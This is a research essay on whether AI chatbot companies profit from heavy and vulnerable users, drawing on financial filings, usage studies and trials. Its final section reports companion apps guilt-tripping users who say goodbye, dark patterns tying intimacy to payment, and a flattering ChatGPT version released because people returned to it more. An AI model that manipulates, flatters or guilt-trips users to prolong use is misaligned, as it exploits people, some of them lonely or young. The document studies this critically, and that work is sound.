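An hour of use that loses money may still be worth having. The company can use the conversations to learn where its chatbot's answers fail and which ones people like, and to train new models if its terms allow. It probably learns less from one person's sixtieth hour in a month than from a new user's first hour, so this is a stronger reason to add users than to keep each one for longer. A company that wants to build a better companion chatbot may be an exception, because it needs to study long personal conversations.

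Heavy use can also help a company protect its market share. Someone who spends the whole evening with one chatbot is not trying a competitor, and a chatbot that remembers months of conversations is harder to leave. Companies may therefore accept losses on heavy users for years. Ichihashi and Kim show that when making a service more addictive costs enough, rival companies would all earn more if they agreed to limit addictiveness, but each has a reason to exceed the limit if the others keep to it. Such an agreement might also help users.

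Investors also look at activity. In the post on OpenAI's business model, Friar says its weekly and daily user counts keep reaching record highs. The weekly count includes a person who asks one question and a person who talks to ChatGPT for eight hours a day equally. The daily count rises when people come back more often. Neither rises when someone already using the app stays another hour, so companies that want to impress investors with these figures have more reason to bring people back every day than to keep them talking. A notification that gets a weekly user to open the app each morning would raise the daily count, even if each visit lasted a minute.

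## Who pays AI companies today?

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from customers who pay by usage, mostly businesses. OpenAI earns money from subscriptions, business customers and, since February 2026, ads. Companion apps earn money mainly from individuals. No AI company has published how much of its consumer revenue comes from heavy users.

### Anthropic's business customers

The best public data come from Anthropic, which makes Claude and plans to go public. It filed a prospectus on October 26, 2026, and an amendment with third-quarter results on November 2. According to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, which draws on both filings, revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion. Of that, $26.3 billion (79 percent) came from metered use and $6.9 billion (21 percent) from subscriptions.

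The metered share of revenue only roughly matches the share that comes from businesses. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, describes metered revenue as coming from enterprise customers, but individual subscribers can also buy more use when they reach their plan's limit, and subscriptions include Team plans that firms buy for their staff. Subscription revenue seems to be growing slightly faster than metered revenue. It was about $3.2 billion in the first half of the year, going by Kahn's figures, and about $3.7 billion in the third quarter alone.

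Sacra also reports how much of Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September came from large customers. The averages in the last column are calculated from its figures.

| Spending over twelve months | Customers | Share of revenue | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | About 11,900 | 74% | $2.2 million |
| Less than $100,000 | About 40 million | 26% | $229 |

Anthropic's revenue is far more concentrated than that of British online gambling operators, where the top 1 percent of accounts supplied 37 percent of revenue. Large customers make up about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's customers, and each spends on average about 9,600 times as much as a smaller customer. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that more than 1,900 of these large customers spent over $1 million and about 250 spent over $10 million.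 The five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of $1.7 billion each.

Most of these accounts belong to businesses, many of which use Claude to write software or build it into their own products. Their spending is not evidence of compulsive use, since a person who can't stop talking to a chatbot does not run up a bill of $2.2 million a year. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes, so a coding agent that reads five million tokens and writes half a million costs $30 before any discounts. A firm may run hundreds of agents a day.

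Office workers who don't program cost their employers much less. They average under $75 a month on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

Anthropic depends on customers using more. In September, its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900 percent. Anthropic estimates that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, yet revenue still rose 47 percent. So the first condition for a harmful incentive, that revenue rises with heavy use, holds for Anthropic as a whole. The second condition, that heavy users are disproportionately vulnerable, is implausible when those users are software firms and banks.

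Vulnerable people could still go unnoticed in the customer counts. Some could be behind the large accounts. If a companion app used Claude to generate its characters' replies, Anthropic would count it as one big business customer, even if a few thousand lonely people supplied most of the app's income. Others could be among the 40 million smaller customers. Someone on Anthropic's most expensive individual plan pays $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, about ten times the average for that group. The published figures don't show how many people are on that plan, or whether they are programmers.

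Anthropic is also under pressure to sell more because it has promised to buy so much computing. Its purchase commitments and leases come to about $895 billion. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, about twice its revenue for the previous twelve months. Kahn points out that Anthropic owes much of this money no matter how little customers use Claude, while many customers can cut their use at short notice.

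In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which cost much more than its long-term contracts, so an extra hour of conversation with a flat-rate subscriber was unusually expensive. If it instead had idle computers that it had already paid for, that hour would cost it almost nothing.

### ChatGPT's subscribers

OpenAI, which has many more consumers than Anthropic, took in $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). By August 2026 its revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). OpenAI says its revenue comes from consumer subscriptions, enterprise products, metered access for developers, and ads, but it has not published a full breakdown like Anthropic's.

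In December 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users, so roughly one user in twelve pays. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, warns against comparing the subscriber total with the 50 million that OpenAI announced in February, because the new total includes business plans. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports that OpenAI also had 9 million paying business users in February. On that basis, the number of payers rose by about 70 percent, from about 59 million to 100 million.

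In January 2026, individual ChatGPT subscriptions in the United States cost $8 a month for Go, $20 for Plus and $200 for Pro. These flat prices limit how concentrated subscription revenue can be. A Pro subscriber pays 25 times as much as a Go subscriber, whereas the top 1 percent of British online gambling accounts lost about 280 times as much as the average account in the bottom 80 percent.

If 1 percent of individual subscribers had Pro and the rest paid an average of $15, the Pro subscribers would supply about 12 percent of subscription revenue. OpenAI hasn't said how many people are on each plan, and the true share could be higher if some people also buy usage credits.

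Subscription revenue looks very concentrated when free users are counted, since a twelfth of ChatGPT users supply all of it. But this measures who pays, not who uses ChatGPT most. Someone can use the free version for six hours a day and pay nothing, or pay $240 a year for a Plus subscription they forgot to cancel.

OpenAI may now try to earn more from the users it has. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company wants employees to focus on raising short-term revenue instead of adding users. That could mean selling more business plans, which would have little to do with compulsive use, or showing more ads to people who already use ChatGPT.

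### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026. Under rules it announced in January, labeled ads appear below answers on the free and Go plans. OpenAI said advertisers would not influence answers or see users' conversations. It also said it would not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted were under 18, or place ads near topics such as health, mental health and politics.

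ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. In April advertisers could reach users only in the United States, but by September 24 OpenAI listed 63 countries, according to Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published in October, put the total at 89 and said that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers in late August at about 20,000.

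OpenAI's ad revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion by August 31, according to the company's announcement, *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That was about 2.5 percent of its revenue at the time. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in early December that the rate had been $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a big online shopping day. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the $3 billion figure may reflect a seasonal peak.

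Ads bring OpenAI $2 billion a year, or very roughly $1.80 for each of the 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay. A Plus subscriber brings in about as much as 130 of them. For now, OpenAI gains far more from persuading a free user to subscribe than from showing that user a few more ads. Ad revenue per user will probably rise, since OpenAI was still expanding ads to more countries in October. The average also doesn't show how much more the people who see the most ads bring in.

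In its August announcement, OpenAI described ChatGPT users who were choosing software, planning a renovation or looking for a job. Someone who spends three hours a night talking about a divorce gives advertisers fewer opportunities than someone who spends ten minutes comparing dishwashers, even where the rules allow ads. So time on ChatGPT probably predicts ad revenue less well than time on Instagram, where ads appear in the feed regardless of what a person came to see.

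### Anthropic's pledge to stay free of ads

Sacra reports that after OpenAI began testing ads, Anthropic promised in a Super Bowl campaign to keep Claude free of them. In a post the same month, Anthropic argued that ads would give it a reason to maximize the time people spend with Claude. It did not rule out revisiting the decision, but said it would explain its reasons if it did.

The October prospectus never mentions advertising, according to Rijo, so it does not repeat the pledge to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. That gives its directors some legal room to turn down profitable ads but doesn't require them to do so.

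The pledge probably costs Anthropic little at present. If the company earned $1.80 a year from each free user, it would need almost 200 million free users to add 1 percent to its revenue. The pledge would be harder to keep if the businesses that supply most of Anthropic's revenue left for a rival. The pledge removes the most direct way of earning money from a free user's extra hours, but Anthropic can still gain if those hours lead the person to subscribe.

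### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta earn most of their money from ads and can profit from a chatbot without charging for it. Google began placing ads in the AI summaries above its search results in 2024. In 2025, it announced tests of ads in AI Mode, a version of search that works like a chat. Its separate Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, according to Sacra.

In December 2025 Meta began using what people say to its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking might later see ads for boots on Instagram. The policy did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea, and Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to target ads.

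In the advertising formula, the conversation raises the price per ad rather than the number of ads. A user's first mention of hiking is worth something to Meta, but the fortieth probably adds little, so Meta has a stronger reason to get people to try the chatbot than to keep them talking for hours. Long conversations may still reveal new interests, and they keep people inside Meta's apps.

Elon Musk's company xAI has sold companionship as part of a general chatbot subscription. In July 2025 it added animated companions to its Grok app, including a flirtatious anime character called Ani, and at first offered them to subscribers who paid $30 a month. The same fee covered other uses, such as help with Python, so even xAI's total subscription revenue would not show how much it earned from companionship.

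### Companion apps

Companion apps supply a very small part of the AI industry's revenue. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated in August 2025 that people would spend about $120 million on them through Apple's and Google's app stores that year, which is less than 1 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The estimate leaves out payments on the apps' own websites, so the true total is higher.

The same firm estimated that the top 10 percent of companion apps took 89 percent of the revenue. This figure measures concentration among apps, so it does not show that a few users supply most of the money. If one app had a million subscribers and nine others had a thousand each, all paying $10 a month, the first app would take 99 percent of the revenue even though every subscriber spent the same amount. Conversely, ten apps could earn equal amounts while each depended on a few people who bought hundreds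 of dollars' worth of credits.

Sacra estimates Character.AI's revenue at $30 million a year. If all of it came from subscribers paying the full monthly price, the app would have about 250,000 subscribers, or a little over 1 percent of the roughly 20 million monthly users it reported in 2025. The number would be lower if some of the revenue comes from ads, and higher if many subscribers pay a discounted price.

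Replika, which gives each user a single companion, appears to have had a larger share of paying users than ChatGPT. In 2023 its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters that 250,000 of its 2 million users paid, or one in eight, compared with one in twelve for ChatGPT now. An annual subscription, which let users make the chatbot a romantic partner, cost about $70. If every subscriber paid that price, Replika earned about $17.5 million a year from subscriptions. Replika's figures are old, and its user count may not be comparable with ChatGPT's count of weekly users.

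A high share of paying users suggests that people who seek companionship are unusually willing to pay for it. It doesn't show that they use the app compulsively, since a person might happily pay $70 a year to chat for ten minutes before bed.

Measuring how much revenue comes from heavy users requires data on both what each person pays and how much each person uses the app. Spending is a fairly good measure of heavy gambling because every bet costs money, but it is almost useless for measuring how much someone uses a flat-rate chatbot. Anthropic has estimated its revenue from customers who break its rules, but no chatbot company has published consumer revenue by hours of use or number of messages.

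## Are the heaviest chatbot users vulnerable?

Some of the heaviest chatbot users are vulnerable, but the evidence suggests most are not. People who use chatbots more tend to report more loneliness and more emotional dependence on the chatbot. But a lot of heavy use is for work, and even among ChatGPT's heaviest voice users, only a small group regularly talks to it in emotional terms. Vulnerability is probably more common among heavy users of companion apps, though the data on those apps are the poorest.

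### How unevenly people use chatbots

Chatbot companies don't publish the share of messages that their top 1 or 10 percent of users send, so the best figures come from users who share their records. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. The median number of conversations per user was 60, and the mean was 162.

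The quartiles imply that the top quarter of users had between 59 and 88 percent of these conversations. Users in the lowest quarter had at most 15 conversations each, those in the next quarter at most 60, and those in the third at most 193. One user from each of these quarters would therefore have at most 268 in total, while four average users had 647, so the top quarter had at least 59 percent. Using the smallest possible counts for the lower three quarters instead gives the maximum of 88 percent. Even that is less concentrated than revenue at British online gambling operators, where the top 20 percent of accounts supplied 89 percent.

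Some of the gap between heavy and light users comes from how long they had held accounts. Counting conversations also treats a single question the same as a three-hour talk, so use could be more concentrated when measured by time.

Young people's use is at least as uneven. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analyzed what 3,363 American children and teenagers typed into chatbot apps on devices with parental monitoring software. Over nine months, the median user typed something on 4 days, while the mean was 12.6 days. Users typically sent 6 messages on a day when they used an app, but the highest daily count was 2,865, equivalent to about three a minute for 16 hours. The software recorded only what users typed on its own optional keyboard, so it missed some use.

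The only detailed records for companion apps come from small groups of volunteers. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analyzed 47 transcripts from Replika users and 98 from Character.AI users. The table compares these transcripts with the two larger datasets. The last column gives the minimum share implied by the published averages and quartiles.

| Data | Median | Average | Minimum share of the total |
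|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per ChatGPT user, four countries | 60 | 162 | Top quarter of users: 59% |
| Days of use per young American | 4 | 12.6 | Top quarter of users: 68% |
| Turns per Replika transcript | 30 | 564 | Longer half of transcripts: 97% |
| Turns per Character.AI transcript | 32 | 64 | Longer half of transcripts: 75% |

A few very long Replika conversations account for nearly all the text. But the volunteers chose what to share, and a transcript may contain only part of what a person wrote, so the table doesn't show that Replika's users differ more from one another than ChatGPT's do.

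Most people who try a companion app don't become heavy users. In a British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 20.2 percent of respondents had used one. Of these, 31.1 percent had tried one only once or twice, and 7.6 percent used one daily. Daily users were about 1.5 percent of the whole sample.

People also tend to use ChatGPT more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. This could be a sign of habit, or people may have found more uses for it. OpenAI says they had also doubled the number of kinds of task they had tried, but that number can only go up because it counts everything a person has ever tried.

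### What heavy users do

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot by how many days they were active. The most active users also had more conversations per day and sent more messages in each. They were more likely than light users to ask for help with tasks such as professional writing and programming, and less likely to use Copilot for entertainment, shopping or small talk. The study found no clear differences by activity level in WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users tend to be technically minded.

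Work fell from 51.6 percent to 32.2 percent of ChatGPT requests on people's own accounts, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026). The figures come from OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers July 2024 to September 2026 and leaves out accounts that employers manage. Some of the decline may therefore reflect people moving their work to a company account. Heavy users affect these percentages more than light users because they send more messages, but OpenAI doesn't report what the heaviest users do.

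Personal use is not necessarily emotional. In the four-country study, personal matters, including translation and questions about health, made up 55 to 64 percent of conversations in each country. But the share of conversations in which people mainly express themselves grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more. Faisal's *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (2026) reports that, according to the document, requests for life advice made up about 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations, and nearly half of those requests were about relationships and other interpersonal problems. A request for life advice can be brief and practical, such as asking how to word an apology to a sister.

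Young people's longest chatbot sessions are often for something other than homework. Maheux and colleagues found that young people used an app as a tool, such as for a math problem, on 62 percent of the days they used it. Sexual role-play and violence each appeared on 15 percent of these days and romantic role-play on 8 percent, with some overlap. Users typed the most on days that involved violence, followed by sexual role-play, romantic role-play and emotional support. Sexual and romantic role-play were relatively more common among younger users and on companion apps. The study didn't measure well-being, so it can't show whether the children who typed the most were worse off than the others.

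### Emotional conversations with ChatGPT

The most detailed research on heavy use and well-being is a joint project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's two parts, an analysis of real conversations and a randomized trial.

For the first part, the researchers had a language model check more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone "honey". No human read the conversations. The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day.

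Every cue appeared more often in power users' conversations, and some appeared more than twice as often. The researchers also surveyed 4,076 people from the two groups. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

Power users differed widely from one another. In a closer analysis of about 6,000 who mostly spoke English, most people showed most of the cues rarely or never. The tenth of users who showed a given cue most often did so regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. Over time, emotional cues stayed level or declined for most users but increased for a small group.

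These results are fairly strong evidence against treating heavy users as a single vulnerable group. They may overstate how emotional heavy use is, because in an earlier sample most cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But someone can have trouble stopping without saying anything emotional. For example, a person who stays up until four in the morning asking about Roman history would trigger few of the classifiers.

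### The four-week trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the trial in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the trial, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Participants decided how much time to spend beyond the daily five minutes.

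| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Yes | For the same time spent, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent |
| Personal topics or free choice | Yes | For the same time spent, personal topics went with slightly more loneliness but less dependence |
| More or less time per day | No | More time went with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less contact with other people |
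| Chatbot or no chatbot | Not tested | None |

Voice had very small effects. Compared with text, the two voices lowered loneliness by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a 1-to-4 scale and emotional dependence by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a 1-to-5 scale. These advantages faded among people who spent longer with the chatbot. Heavy users of the neutral voice had less contact with other people and more problematic use than heavy users of text.

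Even these comparisons aren't purely experimental. People assigned the engaging voice spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with ChatGPT, 42 percent longer than people assigned text. Because the assignment changed how long people used ChatGPT, the researchers' comparison of people who spent equal time partly undoes the randomization. Someone who chats for ten minutes by text may be unusually keen, while someone who does so with the engaging voice may not be.

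The results for time are the most relevant to heavy users, but they are only correlations. In the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT the most, contact with other people fell significantly over the month, and emotional dependence and problematic use rose. The analysis controlled for people's loneliness at the outset and their dependence after the first week, but it couldn't control for events during the month. A breakup, for example, might make a person lonelier and also lead them to talk to a chatbot more.

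Time and problematic use may also be linked partly because the questionnaire is meant to capture "excessive and compulsive use". The measure of emotional dependence is more informative because it covers things like distress at being separated from the chatbot.

Hardly anyone in the trial was a heavy user by ordinary standards. The average participant spent 5.32 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user spent 27.65. After the first week, the average score for dependence was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale. If the effects grow with time spent, people who talk to a chatbot for four hours a day could be much worse off than anyone in the study. But they could also be mostly programmers using it for work, and the trial's results don't show which is true.

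Dependence also occurred among people whose conversations did not resemble companionship. Among people who spent longer with ChatGPT, those assigned non-personal topics became more dependent than those who chose their own. People who had used companion chatbots before the trial also ended it with more dependence and problematic use. They may have brought habits from those apps, or chosen the apps because they were already prone to attachment.

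### How many people are attached to ChatGPT?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week, and 0.03 percent of messages, showed signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". The company looked for patterns of emotional reliance, such as an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

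ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), so 0.15 percent was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI doesn't appear to have updated the estimate. The same share of today's roughly 1.2 billion weekly users would be 1.8 million. The share may well have changed, though, because OpenAI also retrained ChatGPT to respond differently to such users. By OpenAI's own estimate, the retraining cut undesirable responses in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80 percent.

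OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that small differences in method can change the figures considerably. To find enough of the real cases, it has to accept some false alarms. It can also miss people, such as someone who spends every evening in a role-play story and neglects schoolwork but never mentions it to ChatGPT.

We can't tell from the two percentages whether attached users are heavy users. If they sent as many messages as the average user, 20 percent of their messages would have to show signs of attachment to produce the 0.03 percent. If they sent five times as many, 4 percent would be enough. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many messages these users send in total.

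Still, the estimate is small enough to limit how much of ChatGPT's use this group could account for. The formula for the share of revenue from people at risk also applies to messages. If 0.15 percent of users sent 10 times as many messages per person as everyone else, they would account for 1.5 percent of the total. To reach 31 percent, the share of gambling spending that came from problem gamblers in Québec, they would have to send about 300 times as many.

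A broader definition of vulnerability, one that included people who have trouble controlling their use, would change the result. If 3 percent of ChatGPT users had this trouble, as Meta found for American Facebook users in a study it published in 2019, and they sent 10 times as many messages as other users, they would account for 24 percent of all messages. No such survey exists for ChatGPT, and people who have trouble stopping are not necessarily emotionally attached to it.

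### Three kinds of reported addiction

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, studied people who said they were addicted. They searched Reddit for posts about chatbots and addiction, used software to rank the results by relevance, and read the most relevant ones together with some of the comments. Of 794 posts and comments from 14 forums, 334 were accounts of the writer's own addiction. Three researchers then sorted them by theme and found three main types:

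- Escapist role-play (125 cases), in which people become absorbed in stories and characters that they create with the chatbot
- Pseudosocial companionship (86 cases), in which people treat the chatbot as a partner, relative or close friend
- Epistemic rabbit holes (13 cases), in which people can't stop asking questions

The other 110 accounts didn't clearly fit any type. According to Shen and colleagues, chatbots draw people in by giving them exactly what they want for almost no effort. They call this the "AI Genie" phenomenon. For example, users can always start another version of a story they invented, or get affection at any hour.

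Symptoms appeared in 197 of the accounts. In 55 percent of these, the chatbot dominated the person's thoughts or behavior. In 32 percent it interfered with other parts of life, such as schoolwork, and in 23 percent the person had tried to cut down and failed. One user described repeatedly deleting the app and downloading it again. Some people were already vulnerable. In 22 of the role-play cases, the writer had a prior problem with maladaptive daydreaming, which means fantasizing so much that it disrupts daily life.

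The method can't show how common any of this is. Shen and colleagues looked for people who described themselves as addicted, so the sample leaves out heavy users who are content with their use. The size of each group also depends on where the researchers looked. Fans of role-play apps have large forums where they can discuss their habits, while someone who asks ChatGPT too many questions about physics may not think of it as an addiction or know where to post about it. The posts were also written before May 2025, and ChatGPT has since gained hundreds of millions of users.

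The study suggests that a company or researcher who looked only for emotional attachment would miss many people who say they can't stop. Role-play was the most common type, and its users may care more about the story than about the chatbot.

### Is it addiction?

Shen and colleagues cite critics who argue that there is too little evidence of harm or impaired functioning to speak of chatbot addiction. At least 63 people reported on Reddit that chatbots interfered with their lives, which is enough to show that such cases exist. But this only partly answers the critics, because nobody checked the reports or assessed the people clinically.

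The existing scales, including the one Suh and colleagues used in 2026, don't answer the question either. None has the PGSI's long record of use. Most people in both that survey and the trial scored near the bottom, so researchers have had few serious cases from which to learn what a high score means. A cutoff that counted daily users as addicted if they would miss the chatbot would include many people who are happy with it.

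*Chatbot Companionship*, a 2024 study, gives a reason to take that objection seriously. It sorted users of companion chatbots into groups and found the highest scores for problematic use in two of them, "lonely moderate users" and "fulfilled dependent users". People in the second group seem to have had trouble controlling their use without being especially unhappy. They would count as compulsive users if their use harmed them in some other way, such as through lost sleep or money, but not merely because they relied on the chatbot.

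### Does loneliness lead to use, or use to loneliness?

Lonely people have a reason to turn to chatbots, and some evidence suggests they use them differently. In the trial, participants who were lonelier at the start were more likely to share problems and show other emotional cues in their conversations. The month's use can't have caused that initial loneliness, because the researchers measured it beforehand.

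Chatbot use could also make people lonelier if it replaces friends. *Chatbot Companionship* found that people who used companion chatbots more had smaller social networks, but it doesn't show whether they had withdrawn from others or had few friends to begin with. It found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. The two were linked indirectly, through problematic use, so two people who chat for equally long may not be equally lonely.

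Fang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which even short-term chatbot use relieved loneliness. In their own trial, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks, but they also had less contact with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out that something else, such as the holidays, caused both changes.

These findings don't necessarily conflict. A conversation with a chatbot may make someone feel better tonight but less inclined to call a friend tomorrow. People who use a chatbot briefly may feel better without losing much of their inclination to call friends. Lonely people may also come back for the relief, so a chatbot that helps them for an evening might still end up with many lonely heavy users.

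A good test would assign some people to use a chatbot for hours a day and others to avoid it, but few ethics boards would approve assigning such heavy use. Trials so far have involved much less. One of the largest, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots designed to seek a relationship with the user to varying degrees. Participants talked to them for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, a total of at most 200 minutes, which a heavy user of a companion app can exceed in a day. Paying heavy users to cut back, as Allcott and colleagues did with social media, would be more ethical and would show whether their loneliness falls.

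### How the evidence compares with gambling

None of the studies above connects what people pay for a chatbot with how much they use it and whether it harms them. Gambling researchers have measured spending and harm in the same people, while chatbot researchers have done so for use and dependence, but only with light use. Participants in the OpenAI trial were paid $100 instead of paying for a subscription.

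*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes the closest equivalent dataset for companion apps. Researchers surveyed 303 adult users of Replika and Character.AI about their attachment to the chatbot, and 130 of them also supplied usable transcripts. This allows a comparison between what people say about their attachment and what they write to the chatbot. But the people most ashamed of their conversations were probably the least willing to donate them, and the transcripts don't show what anyone spent.

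In most of the national gambling surveys, people with gambling problems spent 10 to 16 times as much as other gamblers. No one knows the corresponding ratio for chatbot use. For ChatGPT, it could be close to 1 if programmers and office workers send as many messages as people who can't stop using it. The ratio is likely to be higher for companion apps, since hardly anyone needs one for a job.

OpenAI could find out fairly easily whether its heaviest users are vulnerable. In November 2024 it showed some ChatGPT users a short pop-up survey and linked the answers to their accounts. If it added a few questions about whether people can stop using ChatGPT and whether their use harms them, it could compare the answers with the hours they spend on it and the plan they pay for.

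## Are chatbots designed to keep people using them?

Some chatbots are. Meta and the companion app Chai trained chatbots to get people to use them more, and tests on users show that the training worked. Popular companion apps also use daily rewards, notifications and emotional appeals to bring people back and sell them upgrades. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" with ChatGPT, but in April 2025 it released a version that flattered users, after tests showed that people liked it and came back to it more often.

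So companies can increase use through design, which is part of the third condition for a harmful incentive. But the tests measured average use, so they don't show whether vulnerable people respond more strongly than others.

A company can increase use by adding features around the chatbot, such as notifications, rewards and paid intimacy. It can also train the chatbot itself to give replies that keep people talking or bring them back.

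### Features of companion apps

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five companion apps: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. From a list of more than 130 apps, they chose the most used of those that focus on simulating a relationship and let users customize a character.

In November 2025, a researcher signed up for each app and followed a script to create a character, try the free features, buy in-app currency and a subscription, and then cancel. The team also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. After the sign-up stage, two people independently reviewed recordings of each app for "dark patterns", meaning designs that benefit the company at the expense of the user's welfare, whether intentionally or not.

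They recorded 276 dark patterns. Many would be familiar from other apps, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny X for declining. Others connected the relationship with payment or regular use:

- Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency the first time they opened the app each day.
- The same three apps assigned levels to the user's relationship with a character, and higher levels unlocked features such as more "intimacy".
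- Paradot told users that it was creating memories, but showed a subscription offer when they clicked to see them.
- Replika put the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion responded warmly when the user bought things for it.
- Linky gave users currency for turning on notifications and sent dozens a day, most of them suggestive. Turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens.
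- Linky also let users spend currency on random draws of cards, much like loot boxes.

When the researcher said they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?" The team didn't test Character.AI, but Shen and colleagues quote a similar appeal from its account deletion screen, which warned that users would lose "the love that we shared".

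The study shows that these features exist in apps that charge money, but not how much they increase use or spending. The researchers used each app only briefly and didn't observe other customers. The count also depends partly on judgment. The reviewers disagreed about 23 of the dark patterns, often because they weren't sure whether ordinary marketing qualified.

*PaRT* (2025) describes a social chatbot that brings up topics based on what it knows about the user, instead of waiting for the user to do so. In a seven-day live test, its conversations lasted an average of 362 seconds, compared with 297 seconds for a passive version, an increase of 22 percent. The chatbot also used current information from the web, so users may have talked longer because they found it more interesting and enjoyable.

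### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which signals to the app that they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12 to 23 percent of conversations across three chatbot datasets. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

The researchers tested how PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish respond when a user says goodbye. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user and exchange four pairs of messages with a companion before saying goodbye. They did this 200 times per app and classified the replies.

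Of 1,000 replies from five companion apps, 37.4 percent were emotionally manipulative. The share was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.AI and 13.5 percent for Chai. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently operate without them.

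Only the chatbots' replies were real, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells". A person who has talked to the same companion for a year might get different replies. De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether the tactics came from training, from developers' instructions or from neither. On Character.AI, for example, users write the characters, so a possessive reply may come from a character that a user wrote to be possessive.

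The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, told them to send a goodbye and randomly assigned the chatbot's reply. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it. The table shows the results of both experiments.

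| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
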